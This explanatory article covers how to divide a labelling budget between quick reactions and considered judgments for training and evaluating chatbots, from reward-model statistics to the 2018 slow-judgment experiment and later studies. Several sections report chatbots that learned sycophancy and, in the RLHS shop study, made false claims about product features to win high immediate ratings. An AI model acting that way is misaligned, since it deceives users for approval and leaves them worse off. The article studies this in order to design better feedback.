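# Allocating a labelling budget between cheap reactions and expensive considered judgments

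## Cheap reactions, considered judgments and what a budget buys

A labelling budget is the money or time a developer can spend on evaluations of examples. Machine learning researchers call these evaluations labels, and use them to train systems and to measure how good they are. Labels from people differ enormously in price. Someone who has just read a chatbot's answer can press a thumbs-up button in a second, or they can look up the answer's sources, follow its advice for a week and then give a verdict. The thumbs-up is a *reaction*, a fast, cheap signal about an item, like a click, an emoji or a 15-second guess. The verdict is a *considered judgment*, an evaluation made after time, research or experience of the consequences. A developer who wants a chatbot whose answers hold up when checked is aiming for favourable considered judgments, and reactions are only evidence of what those judgments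 would be.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, gave the example of a student looking for video lectures. A site that recommends lectures by clicks and likes relies mostly on fast judgments. These sometimes match slow judgments, as when a lecture is inaudible. But a lecture can look useful at a glance and turn out to be full of errors once somebody traces its sources. If finding the errors takes five hours, collecting millions of such evaluations is impractical. In their slides on the project, *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments* (2018), they guessed that one careful evaluation of a lecture takes two hours of expert time, or about $100, while a click takes a second.

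A reaction is one kind of *cheap label*, and a considered judgment is one kind of *expensive label*. The *cost ratio* is the price of an expensive label divided by the price of a cheap one. Cheap labels don't have to come from people. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) priced a human comparison of two chatbot answers at $1.30 and one that language models wrote and judged at about one cent, a cost ratio of roughly 130.

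There is evidence that quick ratings of chatbots differ systematically from accuracy. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one language model four sets of instructions, ranging from "objective" to strongly sycophantic (agreeing with and flattering the user). When a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the objective version stayed accurate 81.9% of the time, the version without special instructions 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%. Yet people who talked with the objective version rated it less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others. The accuracy figures and the ratings come from different conversations, so the study has no case of someone praising an answer and later finding it false. Extra flattery did not earn higher ratings than the model's ordinary manner, so people seem to have penalised disagreement more than they rewarded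 added flattery.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who did tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

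### From preferences to a trained chatbot

To train on human evaluations, a developer has to turn them into numbers. Absolute scores are awkward because a score that was generous for last year's system may be harsh for this year's. Arbital's *Efficient feedback* points out that comparisons avoid the need to keep readjusting the scale. The usual procedure is therefore to show a person two answers to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. Lambert (2025) describes this procedure in detail in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

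The Bradley-Terry model connects these choices to scores. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of someone preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give a 50% chance. A lead of about 0.4 gives 60%, and a lead of 1 gives 73%. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these chances, so the scores have no natural zero.

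A developer trains a *reward model* to predict human evaluations, then uses its scores to train another model. Typically it is a language model whose last layer outputs a single number. For each recorded comparison, training lowers −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer), which raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on score differences, and adds that the score stands for whatever aspects of the answer the annotator was using. The scores therefore also reflect any haste in the annotators' judgments. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists time pressure among the conditions that shape preference data, and notes that an annotator may reward confidence even in a wrong answer.

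The chatbot itself is the *policy*, the model under training, seen as a rule for producing outputs. It writes answers to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score for drifting away from the starting model:

training signal = reward model score − λ × KL(policy, starting model)

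KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and λ sets how heavily that movement is penalised. No person evaluates anything in this loop, and errors in the labels reach the policy through the reward model.

### What 10,000 units buy

Suppose a developer has an old and a new version of a chatbot, and the new one flatters its users more. For each of many prompts, someone looks at both answers and says yes or no to whether the new version's is better. Suppose also that the true share of yeses, meaning the share from people who checked the answers properly, would be 50%. The developer has 10,000 units to spend. A considered judgment costs 100 units and a reaction costs 1.

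The budget buys 100 considered judgments. The standard error of a proportion p estimated from n independent answers is √(p(1−p)/n), the typical distance between the estimate and its long-run average. With p at 50%, this comes to 5 percentage points, so the estimate will land between 45% and 55% about two times in three. The same budget buys 10,000 reactions, with a standard error of about 0.5 points. But if reactions favour the flattering version by 10 points, estimates from them will cluster tightly around 60%. Collecting a hundred times as many reactions would reduce the standard error further but leave the 10-point bias unchanged.

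The scatter around 60% is *noise*, which averages out as labels accumulate. The gap between 60% and 50% is *systematic disagreement*, a difference between cheap and expensive labels that follows a pattern and does not average out. A standard error measures only noise. The developer who bought reactions would therefore report a result ten times as precise as that of the developer who bought considered judgments, but it would be wrong by twenty of its own standard errors.

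Something similar happened to two large American surveys of Covid-19 vaccination. Harvard Gazette's *Vaccination surveys fell victim to big data paradox, Harvard researchers say* (2021) reported that both had tiny margins of error. By the end of May 2021, the Delphi-Facebook survey put uptake at 70% when the official figure was 53%, and the Census Bureau's estimate was 14 points too high.

Reactions can still be the better purchase if their systematic error is small enough. Mean squared error, a common measure of total error, is the square of the systematic error plus the square of the standard error. It is 25 for the 100 considered judgments and just over 100 for the 10,000 reactions. If the reactions' systematic error were 4 points instead of 10, their mean squared error would be about 16, and they would be the better purchase. The two options break even when the reactions' systematic error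 is just under 5 points. A larger budget lowers this threshold because it reduces the standard error of the considered judgments. With a budget of 1,000,000 units, that standard error is only 0.5, and the threshold falls to half a point.

Banerjee and colleagues found a similar dependence on budget when they trained three families of language models. Synthetic preference data produced most of its improvement within the first few hundred dollars, after which adding more either made little difference or made the models worse. Human data helped little at budgets up to $1,000. At $13,000 it beat the best synthetic result on general helpfulness for two of the three families, but it did not do so on summarization for any of them. They attribute the plateau to the quality of the synthetic data. However, a language model judged the final answers. The human labels were also ordinary preferences, made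 without hours of checking, so the study tests price and quantity more than deliberation.

### Substitute, baseline or side information

A developer can use cheap labels in three ways. The simplest is to *substitute* the reaction for the considered judgment and train or measure on it directly. The arithmetic above covers this case. The weakness of substitution is that the developer can't tell from the reactions alone how large the lean is.

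Cheap labels can also serve as a *baseline* that expensive labels correct. Say the developer collects 1,000 reactions and, for a random 90 of the same prompts, considered judgments as well. That spends the 10,000 units exactly. The estimate is then

(average considered judgment on the 90) − α × (average reaction on the 90 − average reaction on all 1,000)

The 10-point lean is present in both reaction averages, so it cancels. The second bracket then measures whether the 90 prompts happened to favour the new version more than usual. Statisticians call the reactions a *control variate*, a cheap quantity that reduces the variance of an estimate of a correlated, expensive one. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (Zhou, Song and Zanette, 2025) applied the method to chatbot comparisons, with AI ratings as the cheap label. The best α is the covariance of the two labels divided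 by the variance of the cheap one. If the cheap average is known exactly, the variance falls by the fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between cheap and expensive labels.

In the 10,000-unit example, a correlation of 0.8 between reactions and considered judgments reduces the standard error from 5 points to about 3.4, and a correlation of 0.6 reduces it to 4.3. At 0.3, combining the two does slightly worse than using 100 considered judgments alone, because buying the reactions leaves budget for only 90 judgments and the reactions predict them too weakly to make up for the lost ten. Real savings can be modest. Zhou and colleagues needed up to 12.2% fewer human labels with a ready-made AI rater, and up to 24.8% fewer after fine-tuning the rater on human judgments.

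The cancellation depends on how the developer picked the 90 prompts. A random draw gives every prompt the same *sampling probability*, the chance that it gets an expensive label. *Active learning* instead lets the learner choose which items get labels, to concentrate human effort on the most informative ones. The chosen prompts are no longer typical, so the developer has to weight each one by the inverse of its sampling probability when estimating the average.

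The remaining use of reactions is as *side information* in training a model to predict considered judgments. *Predicting Slow Judgments*, a project page from Ought, the research organisation that worked with Evans, suggests using quick judgments as noisy labels or as a regularizer, a term that steers training away from implausible solutions. Evans and colleagues argued that a fixed budget may be better spent on a mix of fast and slow judgments than on slow ones alone, provided that the two sometimes coincide and that people state how sure they are.

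Two established fields study versions of this problem. *Multi-fidelity learning* combines sources that differ in price and in closeness to the target. Rex, Qian and Peterson (2026) explain in *Multifidelity-Augmented Gaussian Process Inputs for Surrogate Modeling from Scarce Data* that the cheap source in engineering may be a simulation with simplified physics or a coarse grid. Learning with *privileged information* uses data that exists for the training items but not at prediction time. For example, a model may be trained with a reader's first reactions to last month's answers, then have to judge an answer that nobody has read yet.

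Banerjee and colleagues also split $13,000 between human and synthetic data, spending 95% to 99% of it on the human data. In nearly every case, the mixed runs did worse on average than runs using only the better of the two sources. But they pooled both kinds of data in one training run, so the synthetic preferences substituted for human ones. The result is evidence against pooling, but it doesn't show what would happen if the expensive labels were used to correct the cheap ones, or if the training objective kept the two separate.

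### An average, a predictor or a policy

How far a developer can trust cheap labels also depends on what the labels are for. For estimating an average, such as the share of prompts on which the new chatbot is better, errors on single prompts don't matter if they cancel out. The developer needs an estimate with no systematic error and a small standard error, which the control variate provides.

*Training a predictor* requires more than correcting the average, because each prediction has to be right. Suppose the 10-point lean comes entirely from personal questions, which are a quarter of all prompts and on which reactions favour flattery by 40 points. Subtracting 10 points everywhere corrects the average but leaves the predictor 30 points too high on personal questions and 10 points too low on the rest. To do better, the developer needs expensive labels that show where reactions and considered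 judgments disagree. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) proves a similar result for a simple regression problem in which half the labels are correct and the others carry a small error tied to an irrelevant feature. If a model is fitted to all the labels, its error stays above a fixed floor, however many labels there are and even after fine-tuning. Training on a clean subset that grows with the data brings the error to zero.

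*Optimizing a policy* against the predictor is harder still. The policy that best balances score against the KL penalty is found by multiplying each answer's original probability by e^(score/λ) and rescaling. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) calls this exponential tilting and shows that it can amplify the error when the learned reward departs from true quality. In the running example, if 60% of reactions favour the flattering answer, the Bradley-Terry model scores it 0.405 higher than the plain one. If the starting model produces the two answers equally often and λ is 0.1, the odds after optimization are about 58 to 1, and the chatbot flatters 98% of the time. A 10-point lean in the labels has therefore shifted the chatbot's behaviour by 48 points, although people who check the answers have no preference between them.

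In such over-optimization, according to Lambert, the reward model's score usually keeps rising while the true objective first improves and then gets worse. Even without any lean, more labels help only slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) models the policy as choosing among answers whose true quality follows a bell curve. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of that many random draws lies only about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above the mean. A limit K on the KL divergence separately caps the gain at √(2K) standard deviations. The achievable improvement therefore grows roughly as √min(log M, K). When M is the limiting factor, going from 10,000 to 1,000,000 comparisons increases the achievable improvement by about 22%, and loosening K much beyond log M invites over-optimization.

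That model allows for noisy labels but assumes that they vary around the true quality. Reactions that favour flattery break this assumption, and then neither the number of comparisons nor the formula for K protects against the bias. The policy also moves away from the answers that people originally compared, so Arbital concludes that this kind of training needs continual fresh feedback. Even fresh reactions may have changed by then through *performative drift*, a change in a signal's distribution or meaning caused by the model trained on it.

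## The 2018 experiment on predicting slow judgments from fast ones

To train a chatbot on predicted considered judgments, a developer first needs a way to predict them. Evans and colleagues, who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and at Ought, tried this with answers to factual questions. They asked each person for a fast answer and then a slow one, hid most of the slow answers from a learning algorithm, and scored its predictions of hidden answers. The fast answers were reactions, guesses made within 15 or 30 seconds. The researchers intended the slow answers to be considered judgments, but people turned out not to have thought about them very much.

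By 2018 machine learning had automated many tasks that take a person about a second, such as recognising an object in a photograph. It was much less reliable at predicting a juror's verdict, or a doctor's advice after a thorough examination. The researchers also had a longer-term purpose, which Evans explained in *Predicting Slow Judgment*, the slides for a 2017 talk on the pilot study. He described an AI system that takes whichever action its user would approve of most after, say, five days' thought. He expected a system trained on cheap signals to do well by that standard at first and then to diverge from it. He wanted an alternative that was competitive, meaning that it needed roughly as much data and training time.

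The team had to collect its own data because existing records of careful judgments, such as court verdicts and referees' scores for academic papers, didn't include a quick judgment by the same person or show how long the careful one had taken. A referee might have spent ten minutes or two hours on a paper.

### Two tasks against the clock

In a Fermi comparison, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi's rough estimates, people judge whether one quantity is smaller than another. One question was whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg. Another was whether the population of Moscow, multiplied by the smaller angle between a clock's hands at 1:45, is less than 15 million. People had to answer without looking anything up. In the other task, they judged whether a statement by an American politician or journalist was true, and they could search the web. The fact-checking site Politifact supplied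 the correct answers.

Everyone gave a probability that the statement was true, and aimed to minimize the squared distance between that probability and the correct answer (1 for true, 0 for false). Answering 80% for a true statement gives a squared distance of (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, and answering 50% always gives 0.25.

In Fermi, people had 15 seconds for the fast answer, another 60 to revise it into a medium answer, and another 180 to reach the slow one, so the slow answer came at most 255 seconds after the question appeared. The Politifact periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds, or 480 in all. If everyone used all their time, the slow answer took about 17 times as long as the fast one in Fermi and 16 times as long in Politifact. These ratios are tiny compared with the ratio between a click and two hours of an expert's time.

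The pilot used paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, but the researchers found it hard to design a payment that rewarded honest effort without tempting people to look up the Fermi answers or say 50% to everything. For the main study they recruited volunteers through social media, and Ought's website offered them feedback on their accuracy and on whether things they called 90% likely happened about 90% of the time. In Fermi, 619 people gave 18,577 judgments on 2,379 questions. In Politifact, 594 people gave 7,974 judgments on 1,769 statements. A third of the judgments were slow, so there were about 2.6 slow answers per Fermi question and 1.5 per Politifact statement. The median participant answered only five questions.

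### Simulating a smaller budget

The algorithm had to predict h(q, u, slow), the slow answer of user u to question q. Its loss was the mean squared error over the question-user pairs in the test set:

loss = average of (h(q, u, slow) − predicted h(q, u, slow))²

The target is the person's own answer, whether or not it is right. If Alice settles on an 80% probability that a false statement is true, the perfect prediction is 80%.

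The researchers had a slow answer for every fast one, so they simulated a smaller budget by deleting labels from the training data, which they called masking. Under light masking, 60% of question-user pairs kept only the fast answer, 30% kept the fast and medium answers, and 10% kept all three. Under heavy masking, the shares were 90%, 7% and 3%, which left fewer than 190 slow answers in the Fermi data.

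Heavy masking corresponds to collecting answers in roughly a tenth of the time. Collecting all three Fermi answers takes up to 255 seconds per pair. With heavy masking, the average is 0.90 × 15 + 0.07 × 75 + 0.03 × 255, or about 26 seconds.

For each pair in the test set, the researchers also removed that person's medium answer from the training data and, four times in five, their fast answer. So the algorithm usually had to work from other people's answers to the question and the same person's answers to other questions.

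### What the algorithms predicted

Most of the algorithms were forms of collaborative filtering, the technique of predicting one person's film ratings from those of people with similar tastes. The nearest-neighbour and singular value decomposition (SVD) versions treated one person at three speeds as three different users. The neural versions learned a numerical representation of each person and each question. Hierarchical regression was simpler. It pooled everyone's answers to a question, ignored both the wording and who had answered, and fitted a linear trend over time. These were the mean squared errors:

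| Method | Fermi, all slow labels | Fermi, light masking | Fermi, heavy masking | Politifact, all slow labels | Politifact, light masking | Politifact, heavy masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.115 | 0.125 | 0.134 | 0.127 | 0.130 | 0.133 |
| SVD | 0.102 | 0.113 | 0.112 | 0.124 | 0.126 | 0.127 |
| Linear neural filtering | 0.137 | 0.141 | 0.141 | 0.131 | 0.135 | 0.135 |
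| Neural filtering | 0.136 | 0.136 | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.131 | 0.129 |
| Hierarchical regression | 0.098 | 0.107 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.126 | 0.127 |
| Always guess 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| Clairvoyant | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.242 | 0.242 | 0.242 |
| Clairvoyant Mean | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.112 |

In Fermi, hierarchical regression had a mean squared error 0.040 lower than always guessing 50% when it had all the slow labels, and 0.024 lower under heavy masking. Heavy masking kept about 60% of the gain with about a tenth of the human time. The predictions were still rough, with a root-mean-square error of 31 percentage points with all the labels and 34 under heavy masking, compared with 37 for always guessing 50%.

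The same method's gain over guessing was much smaller on Politifact, at 0.014 with every slow label and 0.010 under heavy masking. The method kept a higher share of its gain under masking, about 70%, but that gain was very small to begin with.

The table doesn't show how much of the surviving gain came from the fast answers. To find out, the researchers would have had to train on the remaining slow answers alone, or spend the same tenth of the time entirely on slow answers. In the pilot, Evans did hold total human time fixed and compared two ways of dividing it, one that produced 9.8 quick judgments for every slower one and one that produced 2.3. He concluded that time for research and calculation helped the models. But the pilot had only 500 questions per task, its target was the correct answer, and the models could see quick judgments about the test questions.

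### The clairvoyant baselines

Two baselines in the table used the correct answers, which a real predictor would not have. One of them, Clairvoyant, predicted that everyone would give the correct answer with complete confidence. It did far worse than guessing 50%, because people hedge and make mistakes.

Its error also measures how good the slow answers were, because the squared distance between a person's slow answer and the truth is the penalty that person was trying to minimise. The average penalty on the slow Politifact answers was therefore 0.242. Answering 50% to everything would have scored 0.25, so by this measure the volunteers barely did better, even with up to eight minutes and a search engine. In Fermi they scored 0.216.

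Clairvoyant Mean used the correct answer less rigidly, predicting people's average response to true statements if the statement was true and to false statements if it was false. In Politifact this beat every real algorithm, so a model that could work out which statements were true would have helped. In Fermi, hierarchical regression with all the slow labels beat Clairvoyant Mean without access to the truth. Other people's answers help show how hard or misleading a question is, and a person's slow answer depends on that as well as on the facts.

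### Why the dataset disappointed

Evans and colleagues concluded that their dataset was unlikely to be good for testing predictions of slow judgments from fast ones, partly because the fast and slow answers were too similar. People usually started near 50% and grew more confident, but their accuracy improved less than the researchers had hoped. The pilot had already shown signs of this problem. By its last and longest period, only 5% of Politifact answers and 6% of Fermi answers had crossed from one side of 50% to the other, and most people stopped well before time ran out. In Politifact, squared error tended to rise with extra time because confidence grew faster than accuracy. The researchers recommended tasks that need more research and in which each bit of extra work improves the answer a little, so that people have a reason to continue. The procedure may also have contributed, since people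 were revising an answer they had just given and could leave it unchanged.

Differences between people were also hard to distinguish from noise. The researchers ranked users by their accuracy on half of the data and checked the ranking on the other half. They could not rule out that the best two thirds were all equally skilled, which is unsurprising given that the median user answered only five questions. Each answer also carried little information. People chose among 20 probabilities, and were often nearly certain on easy questions and close to 50% on hard ones. The researchers suggest collecting many more answers per person, adding practice questions, and asking for richer responses such as ratings or written reviews.

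Finally, the algorithms could not use the wording of the questions. Each task had fewer than 2,500 questions, and the language models the team tried overfitted, learning the training examples too closely to generalise. Without the wording, an algorithm has almost no basis for a prediction about a question nobody has answered yet. Millions of questions might have solved this, and the researchers thought that collecting mostly fast labels could keep the cost down, though they did not know how well that would work.

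The team had also started a third task, in which machine learning researchers judged how useful a paper was for their own work. This task was closer to the intended application because it had no official answer to look up. Too few volunteers took part for the team to use the data.

### What language models have changed

The wording of the questions is no longer much of an obstacle. In the pilot, Evans represented questions with Word2vec, an early method that turns each word into a list of numbers. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) reviews work in which fine-tuned language models predicted the difficulty of exam questions from their text better than Word2vec-based methods did. Current models can also give the approximate weight of a blue whale, so they can supply much of the information that Clairvoyant Mean had.

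A model that predicts human judgments still needs human answers to learn which questions mislead people, because its own mistakes are not a sufficient guide. *What Makes Something Hard(er)?* (2026) argues that a single model's errors reflect both the difficulty of a question and the weaknesses of that model.

Language models have made less progress on the problem of individual differences. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked 32 trained annotators to compare chatbot answers. Each annotator made 100 comparisons on each task they took part in. The annotators then watched replays of their own sessions and explained their choices aloud, which took roughly five times as long per item as recording clicks and viewing times. The researchers gave a language model a few of one annotator's earlier choices and explanations, and it predicted that person's choice on a new item. In the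 researchers' recommended configuration, accuracy rose from 48.2% without examples to 58.1% on harmlessness comparisons, and from 50.0% to 55.8% on helpfulness.

Some of that improvement came from using the annotator's own examples. Averaged over all configurations, these gave accuracy 2.8 points higher on harmlessness and 4.4 points higher on helpfulness than other annotators' examples. Yet the average configuration was not significantly more accurate than always predicting an annotator's most common answer. Adding the click and viewing records generally lowered accuracy. The explanations were for choices people had already made, and the study did not test whether they would have chosen differently after more thought.

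Models could in principle replace the slow label by simulating what people would think after deliberating. Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, tested this with data from America in One Room, an event at which 526 American voters answered a survey before and after deliberating on balanced briefings. Five language models simulated voters with the same demographic profiles and were given briefings between the two surveys. On questions about supporters of the opposing party, the real voters' hostility fell by 0.21 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Hostility among GPT-5.1's simulated voters rose by 0.50 points. With three other models it fell, but by five to seven times as much as among the real voters, and with DeepSeek V3 it barely changed.

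All five models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may do better. The task was also harder than the one in 2018, because the models were given demographic profiles but not the voters' actual first answers. The failure is evidence against inventing considered judgments from profiles, but the study did not test whether a strong language model could predict them from a person's own quick answer.

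### Later attempts to pair quick and considered answers

Nighojkar, Moydinboyev and colleagues (2025), in *Giving AI Personalities Leads to More Human-Like Reasoning*, used a design close to that of the 2018 experiment. They used GPT-4 to generate 45 reasoning problems, each with a premise and a conclusion, and collected 30 fast and 30 slow answers to each from the same people. In the fast round, participants read the premise, solved an unrelated riddle and then judged the conclusion from memory under time pressure. In the slow round, they saw the premise and conclusion together, had two minutes and wrote down their reasoning.

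When a problem described a crime and a suspect who did not fit it, people tended to switch from calling guilt more likely true to calling it more likely false. When the suspect did fit, most kept their first answer. A model could learn such a pattern, and fast answers correlated with slow ones across the dataset. But Nighojkar and colleagues had language models predict each round separately, and left predicting slow answers from fast ones to future work. They also judged their dataset too small for fine-tuning.

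Two minutes is still a short deliberation. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a browser extension asked people to rate a chatbot conversation immediately and again when a related email suggested that they had acted on it. Over two weeks, eight people had 182 conversations and rated 71 of them twice, on average 44 hours apart. Trust ratings changed for 40 of those 71 conversations, and 32 of the changes were decreases. One participant had confidently passed on ChatGPT's account of a workplace policy, then learned from a colleague that the policy had been repealed.

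This design lets people take actual consequences into account in their second judgment, which no countdown timer can do. But there is too little data to train or test much of a predictor. Trust was the only one of five measures that changed significantly (p = 0.045), and the change would not be significant after a standard correction for five tests. The sample was also skewed towards homework, which made up 69% of the captured conversations, and an email on the same topic doesn't prove that someone used the advice.

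Deliberative polls are a larger source of paired answers. *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes their purpose as finding out what a representative group would think if it had the time and resources to consider an issue properly. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) draws on three such events, some of which had a control group that completed both surveys. Control groups matter because answers can change between surveys for reasons other than deliberation.

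### What a good paired dataset would need

The main requirement is a slow judgment that is worth predicting. The researcher should check that it differs from the fast one and is better by some standard, such as accuracy on factual questions or agreement with what people conclude after living with the result. In 2018, a small pilot comparing time limits of minutes and hours would have shown whether the longer limit improved the judgments. People should also give the second judgment without seeing their first answer, as the voters in America in One Room did. The researcher should record the time people spend as well as the time they are allowed.

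Some people should make each kind of judgment twice, because otherwise a predictor's error is hard to interpret. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten participants compare the same pairs of chatbot answers again after three days. They favoured the same answer 73.9% of the time if their first preference had been strong, but only 58.6% if it had been slight. Repeats also give a lower bound on the loss. If two independent slow answers by the same person have a root-mean-square difference of 30 percentage points, even a perfect predictor has a mean squared error of 0.30² / 2 = 0.045. Nearly half of the 0.098 error in Fermi would then be irreducible. The 2018 data contain no such repeats, so nobody knows how much a better algorithm could have reduced the error.

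Each person should judge perhaps a hundred items, as He and colleagues' annotators did, so that the researcher can detect personal habits. Several people should judge each item, so that the researcher can tell a confusing item from a careless reader. The items should include many on which quick and slow answers are likely to differ, but the researcher should also collect slow labels for a random sample, so that estimates of the average gap stay unbiased.

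Recording how people reach their judgments could help, and Evans and colleagues suggested recording their reasoning or web searches. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found that re-reading was more common among annotators who agreed with each other, and that switching back and forth between two answers was more common among those who disagreed. Such records might help identify quick judgments that need a second look, but the click records in He and colleagues' study are a reason not to give them to a model unprocessed.

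The test set should contain questions that never appear in training. In 2018 the researchers split the data at random, so an algorithm could often predict one person's slow answer from other people's answers to the same question. A chatbot's newest answer has no earlier judgments to draw on. Researchers should test the predictor with and without a fast judgment of the new item, because fast judgments that exist only for the training items can help only during training.

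## Two measured gaps between immediate ratings and later judgments

The volunteers in the 2018 experiment changed their answers so little that there was hardly a gap to predict. Two later studies found much larger gaps. In the first, people rated a shopping chatbot's advice before and after they learned whether the product met their needs. In the second, Twitter users reported whether they wanted to see the tweets that the site's algorithm had picked based on predicted engagement. These gaps appeared without anyone deliberating for hours. The shoppers changed their ratings because they learned a fact, and the Twitter users were asked what they wanted to see, which their clicks and replies don't measure.

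### Rating advice before and after the purchase

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, built a simulated online shop. A customer needs a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and can choose among three products. The chatbot has a table of the products' features and prices, which the customer can learn only by asking it. Some entries in the table read "not specified", so the chatbot can either tell the customer that the information is missing or make something up.

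The researchers scored the customer's actual benefit, which they call true utility. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. Any other purchase scores the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best possible score is 1.

The immediate label was the customer's preference between two shops' chatbots straight after the conversations. The later label was the customer's preference after buying something and finding out whether it had the feature, which Liang and colleagues call partial hindsight. They also tried "oracle" hindsight, in which the customer learns about the other products. No people took part in the training. Llama-3.1-70B, a large language model from Meta, played the customer, simulated the outcomes and supplied the preferences.

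The researchers trained two smaller models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, with 10,000 such comparisons for each task. One training method was PPO (proximal policy optimization), which uses reinforcement learning from a reward model. The other was DPO (direct preference optimization), which skips the reward model and directly makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones. Each chatbot learned from only one kind of feedback, so the experiment shows the effect of substituting one label for the other, but not of mixing them.

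When Llama-2-7B was trained with PPO on immediate feedback, its average satisfaction rating reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the benefit to customers fell to −0.71. Only a failed purchase scores below zero, so at least 71% of the simulated customers must have bought a product without the feature they needed. With DPO, the rating was 0.95 and the benefit was −0.51. Partial hindsight raised the benefit to 0.18 with both methods, but the ratings were only 0.41 for PPO and 0.35 for DPO. A developer who compared the chatbots by satisfaction would therefore have chosen one trained on immediate feedback, which left customers much worse off.

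The harm also extended beyond shopping. On HaluEval, which tests whether a model can spot made-up answers, Llama-3-8B's accuracy on question answering fell from 57% to 50% after training on immediate feedback from the shop, but was 58% after training with hindsight.

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B, both trained with DPO, on 200 people. Each person used one chatbot in one of ten shopping scenarios, choosing questions from a menu and reading the chatbot's pre-generated answers. They decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, which gave the regret rate.

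| Feedback used in training | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | Actual benefit | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Partial hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The two chatbots' average immediate ratings differed by 0.05 points, too little to distinguish them with 100 people per chatbot, because the standard error of the difference was about 0.14. Buying more immediate ratings could at best have confirmed that people liked the worse adviser slightly more. The average ratings after the outcome differed by 1.06 points, and 13 ratings per chatbot would have been enough to make that difference twice its standard error.

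The size of the gap also depended on the chatbot. Immediate ratings of the hindsight-trained chatbot correlated with actual benefit, and on average they did not change once people knew the outcome. Ratings of the other chatbot did not correlate significantly with benefit. A developer who measured the gap only on an honest chatbot would have found almost nothing to correct, and would have badly underestimated the gap for a dishonest one.

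The fall from 3.74 to 2.65 must come mainly from buyers whose product lacked the feature they needed, because people who bought nothing received no new information and the other buyers got good news. In the conversations that Liang and colleagues print, such purchases follow a false claim, often about an unspecified feature. One simulated customer who needed 8K resolution bought a $1,010 television because it was the cheapest of the three and the chatbot had assured them it was 8K, although the chatbot's own table gave no resolution for it.

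A learner given only the conversation would have had trouble predicting this, because a false claim about resolution can be identical to a true one. With the product table, it would only have to compare the claim with the entry. A reward model can therefore predict the disagreement in this shop, but only if it has the same information as the chatbot.

### Engagement and what people say they want

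The second study, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025), did not deceive its participants. It audited Twitter's ranking algorithm in February 2023, before the site became X. The algorithm ordered tweets mainly by the predicted chance that the user would engage with them, for instance by replying, retweeting or lingering for two minutes.

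The researchers recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension. It hid the page while it collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each user and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The users then saw all the tweets in random order and reported the emotions and politics of each one, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it. A yes counted as 1, indifference as 0 and a no as −1. Many people took part more than once, so there were 1,730 completed surveys in total. Afterwards the researchers assembled a third feed for each user from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that the user had rated highest.

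Engagement is the cheap label here because platforms collect it for free. The survey took about half an hour and paid participants $10, or roughly 50 cents a tweet. Its instructions suggested spending at most one or two minutes on each tweet, so the answers are more deliberate than a click but still quick. The researchers measured the gap indirectly, by asking participants about a feed that an algorithm had built to maximise engagement rather than recording what they clicked on.

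Over all tweets, people rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher than the most recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, they rated the algorithm's choices 0.18 standard deviations lower. According to the supplement to Milli and colleagues' 2023 version of the paper, people did not want 22% of the political tweets that the algorithm picked, compared with 16% of those in the chronological feed. Over all tweets, the unwanted share was 13% in both feeds. Yet in Twitter's own experiments, the algorithm had increased the time people spent on the site.

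The same supplement allows a comparison of all three feeds, plus a variant of the third that penalises hostility. The figures are differences from the chronological feed, in standard deviations:

| Outcome | Engagement-based | Stated preference | Stated preference with hostility penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author's anger, all tweets | 0.47 | 0.11 | −0.06 |
| Author's anger, political tweets | 0.75 | 0.21 | −0.28 |
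| Partisanship | 0.24 | 0.04 | −0.17 |
| Hostility towards the opposing side | 0.24 | 0.05 | −0.25 |
| Reader's anger, all tweets | 0.27 | 0.10 | −0.04 |
| Reader's happiness, all tweets | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
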